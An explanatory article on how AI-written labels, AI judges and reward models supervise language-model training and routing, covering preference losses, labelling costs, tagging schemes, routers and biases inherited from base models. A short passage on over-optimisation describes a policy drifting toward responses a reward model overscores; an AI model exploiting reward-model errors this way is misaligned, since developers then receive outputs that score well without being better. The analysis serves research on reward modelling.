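# AI-written task labels and reward-model scores as training supervision: how they introduce bias and miss distinctions

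## How one model's judgments become another model's training signal

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers requests usefully, which requires judgments about which answers are good. For some years, paid people made most of those judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps in the classic method, known as RLHF. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

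Language models now supply many of these verdicts. AI feedback means labels, criteria, preferences or scores that a model produces and that developers use to train or select another model. The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model labelled responses for harmlessness while people labelled them for helpfulness (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

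In mathematics and programming, a developer often doesn't need a model's judgment, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. Most writing can't be checked this way. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) name creative writing among the tasks that can have several good outcomes and treat any learned score for such tasks as a proxy for what the developer wants.

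### One prompt through the pipeline

A request for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died might be one of many thousands of prompts used in training. Developers arrange the training stages differently, and some leave stages out, but a full pipeline runs roughly as follows.

A language model reads the prompt and attaches a task label, which is a tag, category or short description of what the prompt asks for. "Email drafting", "creative writing" and "emotional support" would all be defensible here. The choice matters if later stages depend on it, since a grader set up for business email may reward brevity where one set up for emotional support would reward warmth. Zhong and colleagues describe two reward models that treat prompts differently by kind. One receives different standing instructions for different domains, and the other has a component that determines which objectives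 should count for the task.

Next the policy, which is the model in training, writes several letters. Four will do for this example.

AI feedback can take three further forms in grading. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as three points for acknowledging the death plainly, two for a specific offer of help, and two for refraining from advice on how to grieve. One model may write the rubric and another apply it. A preference pair consists of two of the letters and a label marking the better one. A score is a number assigned to a single letter.

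The grader may be an AI judge, a language model given grading instructions in plain language. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard the order and length of the answers, explain its decision briefly, and finish with A, B or a tie. The grader may instead be a reward model, trained on earlier comparisons. To make the most common kind, a scalar reward model, a developer replaces a language model's word-predicting output layer with a small one that gives a single number after the model has read the whole response. A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning first.

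Finally, an algorithm changes the policy's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the policy becomes more likely to write letters like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write ones like the low-scoring ones.

Developers commonly have an AI judge label a large set of preference pairs, train a scalar reward model on them, and then use that model's scores to train the policy. A quirk in the judge then reaches the policy through the reward model, which was trained without the judge's instructions.

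### How one preference pair trains a reward model

The link between pairs and scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has an underlying strength r and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, a large positive difference gives a value close to one, and a large negative difference gives a value close to zero.

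Suppose a reward model early in its training scores letter A at 0.2 and letter B at 0.5, and the AI judge has picked A. The model's scores imply a probability of sigmoid(−0.3), or about 0.43, that A wins. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the judge's verdict, which is 0.85 here. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, which raises A's score relative to B's. If the scores move to 0.6 and 0.3, the probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

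The strength of each push is proportional to one minus the predicted probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this weighting to automatic selection of hard examples. In the case above, the weight starts at 0.57. Once A leads by three points, it drops to about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training. But the formula does not separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones, so a fallible judge's errors can also get large weights. If the reward model has learned from other pairs to score the better letter three points higher, and the judge has marked the worse one as the winner, the weight is 0.95, close to its maximum.

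The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, a condolence letter that scores 2.1 isn't necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1.4.

The label also records only which response won, not why. If A was both warmer and longer than B, the pair supports "warmer is better" and "longer is better" equally well, and the reward model can only distinguish the two using other pairs in which the warmer response isn't also the longer one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity. A large number of pairs may also provide less evidence than the count suggests. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the three-step recipe, labellers ranked between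 four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs overlap so heavily that shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI weighted them to count as one group.

### What developers do with a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. Rejection sampling generates and scores responses the same way, then trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

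Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, although an AI judge or an existing reward model may well have chosen the winners. It keeps a frozen copy of the policy as a reference. For each pair, it computes how much more probable the current policy makes the chosen letter than the reference does, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected letter, and puts the difference through the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy's own probabilities thus replace r. Training widens the margin between the two letters, often by making both less probable but reducing the rejected letter's probability much more.

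In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses during training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the four condolence letters score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The algorithm makes the first letter's wording more likely and the last two letters' wording less likely, while a penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference copy. Because of the division, scores of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 would produce the same advantages, so small and possibly meaningless differences in a grader's scores can affect the policy as much as large ones.

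### Why developers use AI feedback

Developers train models on other models' judgments mostly because it is cheap. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference pair costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project. Their AI-labelled pairs cost $0.0102 each for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Those prices cover generating the text and collecting 32 separate verdicts per pair from the judge, a mid-sized open model called Qwen-3-32B. A single verdict on a helpfulness pair works out at about three hundredths of a cent. For $1,000, a developer could get 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled helpfulness pairs.

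Estimates of the cost of human annotation vary. Lambert gives $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, estimates its own annotation cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Even if a human-labelled pair cost $0.10, an AI-labelled pair would be five to ten times cheaper. AI labelling is also much cheaper for plain category labels, which are closer to task labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 comments for $416, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, plus about $6 for initial filtering.

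Human annotation is also slow. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. The Skywork team, with fewer than twenty trained annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. At that rate, labeling the 105,000 helpfulness pairs of Banerjee and colleagues would have taken eight months to a year.

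Evidence is mixed on whether the cheap pairs are as good as human-labelled ones. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three small models on equal budgets, AI-labelled data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. But most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off or got worse. Results from human data kept improving, and at $13,000 the best human source overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, though it never caught up on summarisation. The researchers suspect that the synthetic results were limited by the quality of the data, all of which one small model wrote and one judge labelled. Another AI judge evaluated the finished models, which may have favoured those trained on an AI judge's labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests keeping some people involved, since human-verified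 pairs made up only a couple of percent of its final training pool but, according to the team, produced most of the gains.

Developers also value consistency. One model can judge a hundred thousand pairs under the same instructions, whereas human annotators tire and may interpret the guidelines differently. The Qwen judge gave 32 verdicts on each pair, and on average 92% of them matched the majority verdict for that pair on helpfulness and 88% on summarisation.

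### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Taking the majority of 32 verdicts reduces random error, which varies in direction, but not systematic error, which skews verdicts the same way across many cases.

Suppose experienced readers would give a plain condolence letter 7 out of 10 and a florid one 6.5, and that an AI judge's marks scatter around those values in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With one mark per letter, the plain letter scores higher about 57 times in 100. Averaging 100 independent marks per letter cuts the scatter to a tenth, and the plain letter then scores higher about 96 times in 100. Now suppose the judge also adds one point for florid prose, so that the florid letter's marks centre on 7.5. The florid letter then scores higher about 57 times in 100 with one mark each and about 96 times in 100 with the average of 100, so collecting more marks makes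 the wrong ranking more likely.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI feedback as biased wherever the AI judge's probability of preferring one of two responses to a prompt differs from a person's. Collecting more labels from the judge gives a more precise estimate of the judge's probability, but no information about how far it is from the human one. Measuring that difference requires an outside reference judgment, from experts, crowds or some other source, that the tester treats as correct.

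Banerjee and colleagues warn that their judge's high self-consistency does not mean it reflects human preferences. In a small check against human judgment, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with an AI judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. This is mildly reassuring, but the check covered only the judge that graded the finished models, not the Qwen judge whose labels trained them.

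Once a reward model is trained, its errors can cause trouble even if they average zero across letters. A scalar model gives essentially the same score each time it reads the same letter, so scoring the letter again won't average out the error. Suppose 16 letters are equally good, and the model's errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring letter's score will overstate its quality by about 1.8 points on average. The overstatement is about 1.0 point with four letters and 2.3 points with 64. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, therefore selects for errors in the reward model's scores as well as for quality, and the overstatement grows with n.

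Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times and shifts the policy towards whatever received inflated scores, which is how over-optimisation begins. The policy's responses also become less like those the reward model was trained on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model must then extrapolate to text unlike anything in its training data, and that even slight rewording can change its scores substantially.

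## Task labels written by language models

A language model often labels a prompt by the kind of request it makes before a grader scores any response to it. Developers use these task labels to choose training prompts, so that a few popular kinds of request don't dominate the training set. They also use them to train routers, small models that read a prompt and pick which of several language models should answer it. Training a router doesn't change the models it chooses between, but the router learns from the same AI judgments as a policy does. Its errors are also easier to count, because each one sends a prompt to the wrong model.

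Although a task label doesn't rate the quality of a response, it has an effect when a developer treats all the prompts under it alike, whether by sampling them as one group, averaging their scores or giving them all to one model. Any difference between prompts that the label leaves out is then lost at that step.

### Tagging without a fixed list

In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to tag prompts from 17 public training datasets with the intentions behind them and to briefly explain each tag. They gave it no list of permitted tags, an approach called open tagging. ChatGPT tagged a request to list three healthy breakfast foods with "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health".

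Without a fixed list, ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 distinct tags, many of them the same idea in different words. Lu and colleagues reduced the number in a four-step process called normalisation. They first dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Removing differences in capitals, punctuation and word endings left 7,157. They then converted each tag into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged tags with similar vectors, which left 6,587. For example, "request for more information" and "specific information request" both became "information request". Finally, they looked for tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", and treated each group as one tag.

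The first step, a frequency filter, removed more than nine-tenths of the distinct tags. Most were probably stray wordings, but the filter would also remove tags for rare kinds of request. It ran before the merging steps, so it counted different phrasings of the same tag separately. If ChatGPT had tagged 45 requests for villanelles, a strict verse form, with three phrasings used 15 times each, the filter would have removed all three before they could be combined. The prompts would stay in the data under broader tags such as "poetry".

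### Choosing training prompts by tag

InsTag was first used to select training data. Lu and colleagues measure a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags it covers, and its complexity by the average number of tags per prompt. To build a small training set, they pooled 306,044 conversations and sorted them by number of tags. Their algorithm goes down the list and takes a conversation only if it adds a tag not yet covered in the current pass. When it reaches the end of the list, it starts a new pass, and it stops once it has 6,000 conversations. The selected conversations averaged 16.56 tags, compared with 4.48 in the pool.

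A 13-billion-parameter model trained on this set scored 6.44 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39. GPT-4's scores vary by about this much when it repeats a grading, so the result is better read as a tie, achieved with a twentieth of the data. On the writing questions, training on the smaller set led to lower scores, 8.4 to 8.55 compared with Vicuna's 9.25.

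A more controlled experiment varied coverage while holding the size of the set and the average number of tags constant. Scores rose with coverage, although they were roughly flat between 50% and 90%, so the tags carry some useful information about training data. But selection by coverage gives every tag equal importance, and the number of tags per subject depends on the tagger. If it divides programming into 500 tags and poetry into five, a sample with ten prompts per tag could contain 5,000 programming prompts and 50 poetry prompts and still count as balanced.

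### What the quality check could not find

Lu and colleagues tested the normalised tags for precision and consistency, using GPT-4 as the main checker. In the precision test, GPT-4 read a prompt with its tags and listed any wrong tags, and a single wrong tag failed the case. In the consistency test, it read several prompts that shared a tag and listed any where the tag's meaning had shifted. GPT-4 passed 96.1% of 2,000 precision cases and 86.6% of 2,000 consistency cases.

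Three people checked only 40 of these 4,000 cases. A majority of them passed each of the 40, but a true failure rate of about 7% could still produce that result. The paper also reports an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.92 between GPT-4 and the human majority on precision. Kappa is zero or undefined when one rater passes every case, so that figure presumably includes cases beyond those 40.

The researchers planted errors to see whether the checkers would notice. They replaced some tags with similar but wrong ones, and in the consistency test they swapped in prompts that didn't belong. GPT-4 accepted only 6.1% of the wrong tags and 7.8% of the mismatched prompts. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't approving everything, and that most of the tags ChatGPT wrote fit their prompts.

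Neither test checks for missing tags. The precision test instructs GPT-4 to list incorrect tags and to return an empty list if it finds none. Suppose a user requests a Shakespearean sonnet, which has a fixed metre and rhyme scheme, and the tagger labels the prompt "poetry". The tag passes the precision test because it is correct, and it passes the consistency test because every other prompt with that tag is also a request for poetry. A tagger that labelled every creative prompt "writing" could score higher on both tests than one that attempted finer distinctions and sometimes made mistakes.

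To find omissions, a tester would need people to list the distinctions that matter in each prompt, and would then measure recall, the share of those distinctions that the model tagged. Lu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT missed some tags, and that this partly explains why small differences in average tag count did not reliably predict performance.

They also trained a smaller model to imitate ChatGPT's tagging, for use where ChatGPT would be impractical. Its F1 score, which drops for both wrong and missing tags, was 31.8% when the wording had to match exactly and 73.4% when near-synonyms counted. The score treats a tag as missing only if ChatGPT had written it.

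### Zooter: averaging scores over a tag

Much of the same team then combined task labels with reward-model scores in *Routing to the Expert* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Their router, Zooter, chooses between six models of 13 billion parameters each. All six are now far out of date, but the method is a simple example of using one kind of AI feedback to correct another.

The researchers drew ten prompts for each tag to make a training set of 47,986 prompts with 6,270 different tags. All six models answered every prompt, and a reward model called QwenRM scored the answers. The scores were noisy. When QwenRM's scores for the six answers to an MT-Bench question lay close together, the answer it ranked first tended to be worse. To reduce the noise, Lu and colleagues blended each model's score on a prompt with that model's average score over all the prompts sharing its tag:

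r* = βr + (1 − β)r_tag

Here r is the model's score on the prompt, r_tag is the tag average, and β sets the balance between them. At β = 1 the router learns from individual scores alone, and at β = 0 from tag averages alone. Softmax turns the six blended scores into shares that add up to one, with the largest share for the highest score. The router, a small model with 86 million parameters, learns to predict these shares from the prompt. When a user's prompt arrives, only the model with the largest predicted share has to answer it.

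The researchers compared values of β by the router's mean rank. They ranked the router against the other systems on each of 26 test subsets and averaged the ranks, so lower is better.

| β | Mean rank, all 26 subsets | Mean rank, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tag average only) | 2.06 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| 0.3 | 1.97 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 3.12 |
| 0.7 | 2.31 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 2.31 | 3.12 |
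| 1 (individual score only) | 2.34 | 3.25 |

Tag averages alone did much better than individual scores alone, and on MT-Bench they beat every blend. The advantage of 0.3 over 0 is small and was measured on the same test subsets as the team's main results, so it could partly reflect chance. It is safer to conclude that QwenRM's scores for six answers to a single prompt were so unreliable that the router usually did better with the average for similar prompts.

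QwenRM and the other reward models were weakest on knowledge, mathematics and code. Lu and colleagues had all six models answer three tests in these areas and a reward model choose among the answers. The average score was 38.6 with QwenRM and 40.1 with UltraRM, the two best reward models overall. Using WizardLM, one of the six models, for every question would have scored 44.2. An oracle, which always picks a correct answer if any model gave one, scored 75.3.

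The oracle figure overstates what a perfect judge of ability could achieve. One of the tests is multiple choice with four options, and if six models guessed independently, at least one would be right 82% of the time. But lucky guesses don't explain why choosing between the models' answers did worse than always taking WizardLM's.

Zooter scored 34.2 on these three tests. Lu and colleagues compare it mainly with Llama-2-Chat, which scored 32.3 and which they treat as the best single model on average. In their results, Zooter came first on 44% of the 26 subsets, against 31% for Llama-2-Chat and 25% for WizardLM. But using WizardLM for every query, without a router, would have given a slightly better mean rank over all the subsets (1.83, against 1.94 for Zooter and 2.23 for Llama-2-Chat).

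### How averaging loses a sonnet

An invented example shows what information the averaging loses. Ten prompts are tagged "poetry", and all the scores they receive are assumed to be right. Nine ask for simple verses, and on each, model A scores 2.0 and model B scores 1.0. The tenth asks for a strict sonnet. Model A breaks the metre and scores 0.5, while model B keeps it and scores 2.0.

Over the ten prompts, A averages (9 × 2.0 + 0.5)/10 = 1.85 and B averages (9 × 1.0 + 2.0)/10 = 1.10. With β at 0.3, the blended scores for the sonnet are:

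A: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.85 = 1.445

B: 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 1.10 = 1.37

Softmax turns the sonnet's own scores into a share of 82% for B, but blending lowers that share to 48%. The router therefore learns to send the sonnet to A, the model that can't write one.

Averaging is attractive because it reduces noise in the scores. With ten prompts under a tag and β at 0.3, a prompt's own score contributes 37% of its blended score and the other nine contribute 7% each. If every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the blended score's error has a standard deviation of about 0.43. This gives the router a much cleaner signal when the prompts are alike, but when one of them is different, the other nine scores together outweigh its own correct score.

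Small changes would be enough for B to win on the sonnet. This would happen if β were above one third, or if two of the ten prompts were sonnets with these scores. A separate "sonnet" tag would also work if the tagger wrote it and normalisation kept it. A developer can't easily tell an exception from an error, because a surprising score on a single prompt looks the same in both cases.

Averaging reward-model scores over examples with the same tag doesn't remove systematic error either, such as a bias toward florid verse that the reward model learned in its own training.

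### A taxonomy generated in advance

A developer can have a language model write the categories first, instead of letting tags accumulate and tidying them up afterwards. In *Task-Aware LLM Routing*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this for a router called TRouter. They gave GPT-4.1 six broad domains, including mathematics and creative writing, and had it expand the list to ten. GPT-4.1 then divided each domain into up to ten subcategories and each subcategory into up to five difficulty levels. It reviewed the categories for overlap and gaps until three rounds in a row produced no change. This process produced 447 task types with GPT-4.1 and 380 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

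People had little part in deciding whether these were the right categories. Liu and colleagues say that three PhD-level researchers tried several times to write a good set of task types and failed, even in their own areas of expertise. This explains why they used a model, but it also means there was no human taxonomy to compare with the model's.

TRouter estimates the probability that a given prompt belongs to each of the 447 types. It then predicts each candidate model's performance and cost as a weighted average over the types. This assumes that, once the type and the model are known, the prompt itself has no further effect on performance. Zooter's tag averages rely on much the same assumption, though TRouter can divide a prompt's probability among several types.

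The assumption did surprisingly little harm. Liu and colleagues score a router by its performance minus its cost, summed over three weightings. With training data from the tasks used in testing, TRouter scored 0.5925 with the assumption and 0.5926 without it, while a router with no task types scored 0.5741. With only generated training data, the assumption raised TRouter's score from 0.5159 to 0.5274.

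Finer labels raised the score when the training data came from the test tasks, from 0.5641 with the ten domains to 0.5809 with subcategories and 0.5925 with all 447 types. With generated data, the order reversed, and the ten domains scored highest, at 0.5402. A router trained on a detailed taxonomy has more distinctions to learn, and some of them may not hold for real users' prompts.

After training, TRouter's first guess at the type was right about 30% of the time, and its top five guesses included the right type about 70% of the time. Random guessing among the 447 types would be right about 0.2% of the time. On Alpaca, a mixed collection of everyday requests and the least uniform of the four test datasets, the first guess was right only 3% of the time. Language models also assigned the types that counted as right, so the 30% measures how well a small model predicts a larger model's labels,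 not how often a person would agree with either model.

Many of the mistakes on Alpaca came from prompts that fit several types, but allowing several labels per prompt made no significant difference to routing. Accurate labels also made little difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced TRouter's guesses with the assigned types in the generated-data setting, the score rose only from 0.5274 to 0.5325. Confusing two neighbouring types does no harm if the same model is the best choice for both.

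TRouter's evidence about performance is itself doubtful for creative writing. In the generated dataset, GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, graded each candidate's response with GPT-4.1's answer as the reference. This is reasonable for a mathematics question, but when the task is to invent a character, it makes one model's attempt the standard for all the others. Liu and colleagues found little difference between large and small models on easy and medium character-creation tasks, and suggest sending stylistic writing at those levels to small models. Small models may be good enough for it, but a judge that can't recognise better writing would produce the same scores, and the router would learn to choose the cheap model in either case.

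### Routers trained on invented questions

TRouter's use of generated data depends on a strong generator. In *Routing with Generated Data*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens with weaker ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Exaone-3.5-7.8B each write 5,000 questions with answers for each of four benchmarks from short task descriptions. They then trained several routers on this data and tested them on real questions.

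Routers that relied on the generated answers lost the most accuracy. When choosing among six large models, a router called LLMRank reached 65.6% accuracy with real training data and 57.1% with Exaone's questions and answers. The team's own router, CASCAL, ignores the generated answers and scores each model by how much it agrees with the others, giving more weight to confident models. Its accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 61.1%. Among six small models, LLMRank and another answer-based router, Avengers, did slightly worse with Exaone's data than a majority vote of three models picked at random.

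The generators often answered their own questions incorrectly. Niu and colleagues used the majority of three answers from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the reference. Exaone's answers matched it on 65.6% of its general-knowledge questions and 75.4% of its medical ones, and Qwen3-32B's matched on 75.1% and 79.0%. A router trained on either generator's answers would learn to favor models that repeat its many mistakes.

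Weak generators also wrote questions that failed to separate strong models. A question that every strong model can answer doesn't help in choosing among them. The researchers ranked the models by their agreement with one another, first on real questions and then on generated ones, and measured how well the two rankings matched (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). The average match for the small models was between 0.74 and 0.84. For the large ones, it was 0.30 with Gemini's questions, 0.03 with Qwen's and −0.14 with Exaone's.

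Filtering the generated questions recovered part of the lost accuracy. Niu and colleagues had Exaone write 20,000 questions and kept only those on which the two strongest models and at most two others agreed with the majority answer. This raised CASCAL's accuracy from 61.2% with all 20,000 questions to 62.3%, compared with 63.6% with real data. Meta-Router instead uses a small number of expert verdicts to correct many cheap ones.

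CASCAL relies on agreement between models, so if five models share a misconception and the sixth is right, it counts against the sixth, and the filter discards the question. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so the team removed benchmark tasks without a fixed set of answers. Two good condolence letters, for example, won't match word for word, and a phrase that several models agree on may just be a cliché.

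### How much a good label can do

Researchers have designed many routing methods since Zooter, but their performance differs little. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues, an unrelated team at Rice University and Amazon, tested 21 methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions. The average accuracies of the top five were within 0.22 percentage points of each other. Zooter had the highest, at 77.01%, but a simple method that looks up the most similar training prompts reached 76.95%. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle.

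Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general and very little about which will succeed on a particular prompt. The gap between the routers and the oracle is concentrated on prompts that few models answer correctly. On the RouterBench benchmark, these were 13% of the prompts and accounted for 64% of the gap. With about ten times as much data, larger text encoders and full fine-tuning, eight routers improved by only 1.24 points on average.

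On this evidence, the missing information may not be in the prompt, or not in a form that a small router can extract. If so, better task labels won't help much. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) is more favourable to labels. Lee gave 294 questions to 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and ran the experiment twice. The questions covered seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. When an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in both runs, the best single model failed on 29 questions that at least one other model answered correctly.

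A table assigning one fixed model to each task type recovered 21 of the 29. Separate assignments for each language recovered two more. The remaining six were 2% of all the questions, so a learned router could gain very little. Routing with the table Lee finally adopted produced 262 correct answers for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 from the best single model.

This is the best evidence in favour of coarse labels, but it has important limits. Lee used the same 294 questions to choose the table and to measure its success. Each task type has 42 questions, so part of the best model's lead over the other 13 will be luck. Each type also came from a different source dataset, so the labels were correct by construction and no model had to guess them. A program could check the answers to every type, from arithmetic to coding, and the experiment included no stories, poems or other work whose quality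 is a matter of judgment.

The two studies partly disagree. Within single domains such as mathematics, Lu and colleagues found that routers performed well below the oracle, whereas Lee found little left to gain within most task types. The studies used different questions and models, and Lee's use of hindsight probably overstates the table's performance. Both results are compatible with a modest role for labels. A label that separates coding from translation may capture much of the available benefit when a service handles many unlike tasks. But it can't help choose different models for two coding prompts, or for a simple verse and a sonnet.

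### When small labelling errors change the answer

A labeller can be accurate overall and still produce labels that lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They had language models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from published social-science studies, tested hypotheses with those labels, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Between 31% and 50% of the conclusions from the models' labels were wrong, depending on the model, with the strongest models at the lower end.

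Such high rates are possible because errors can be more common in one group than in another. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts from each of two political parties, and 20% of each party's posts are actually hostile. A model labels the first party's posts perfectly but wrongly marks another 10% of the second party's posts as hostile. Its labels are 95% accurate overall, but they put the share of hostile posts at 20% for one party and 30% for the other, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

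A router can go wrong in the same way because it compares models' average scores within a label, and mislabelled prompts that favour one model can reverse the comparison. Even when 95% of labels are correct, a developer needs to know where the errors are and whether correcting them would change the choice of model.

The 31% to 50% figures count wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, often in cases where the evidence was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so they don't estimate how much wrong labels harm training. A router that picks the worse of two nearly equal models performs almost as well. In data selection, a wrong label may only replace one prompt with a similar one. TRouter's results also changed little with the model that wrote its taxonomy. With training data from the test tasks, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.5925 with GPT-4.1's task types and 0.5836 with Gemini's.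 The danger is greater for a rare kind of request that needs different treatment from similar requests, and an average over all prompts will barely show the harm.

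## Where a reward model's biases come from

A reward model can pick up biases from the language model it is built on or from whoever labelled its preference pairs. Both kinds of bias are present before any policy trains on its scores. If the labeller is a language model, it may also favour its own writing or that of a related model.

### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models trained on the same preference data can still score the same answers differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by some of the same researchers. They gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a reply. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. Another, which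 the same developer built on Meta's Llama using the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The 2026 study covers ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. It uses 54 wordings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers scored 263 words, rather than the whole vocabulary, from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two kinds of concern. Agency words relate to individual goals ("success", "skills") and communion words to relationships ("love", "friends").

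The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, whereas a model that gave "love" a high score regardless of the question would have ranked it high both times.

The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.40 means that a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models still favoured communion overall, but less than the Gemma-based models did. On average, their ten top-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

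A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave mixed results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as expected from a real difference in values. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions, which looks more like a bias toward those words than a difference in values.

The ten models differ in size and developer as well as base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, whereas the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same split in the underlying language models. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers, and found the split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

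They also worked backwards to the reward that would turn one language model into the other. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as an implied reward. The plain ratio gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

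score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gave a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gave it 0.5, the score would be a weight of 0.3 times a log ratio of 1.61, or about 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

By this measure, the token "Freedom" most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. These comparisons use a single question, so they show how widespread this contrast is but not how many others exist.

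### How much preference data shrinks the gap

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. They trained one model from each base on Skywork v0.2, a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, and saved checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

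Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The choice of collection made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. AI labels make it practical to label that many pairs, but the judge that produces them is also built on a base model, so they could replace one inherited bias with another.

A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after training on 100,000 pairs, the largest amount tested. Two reward models from another team, built on different base models, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

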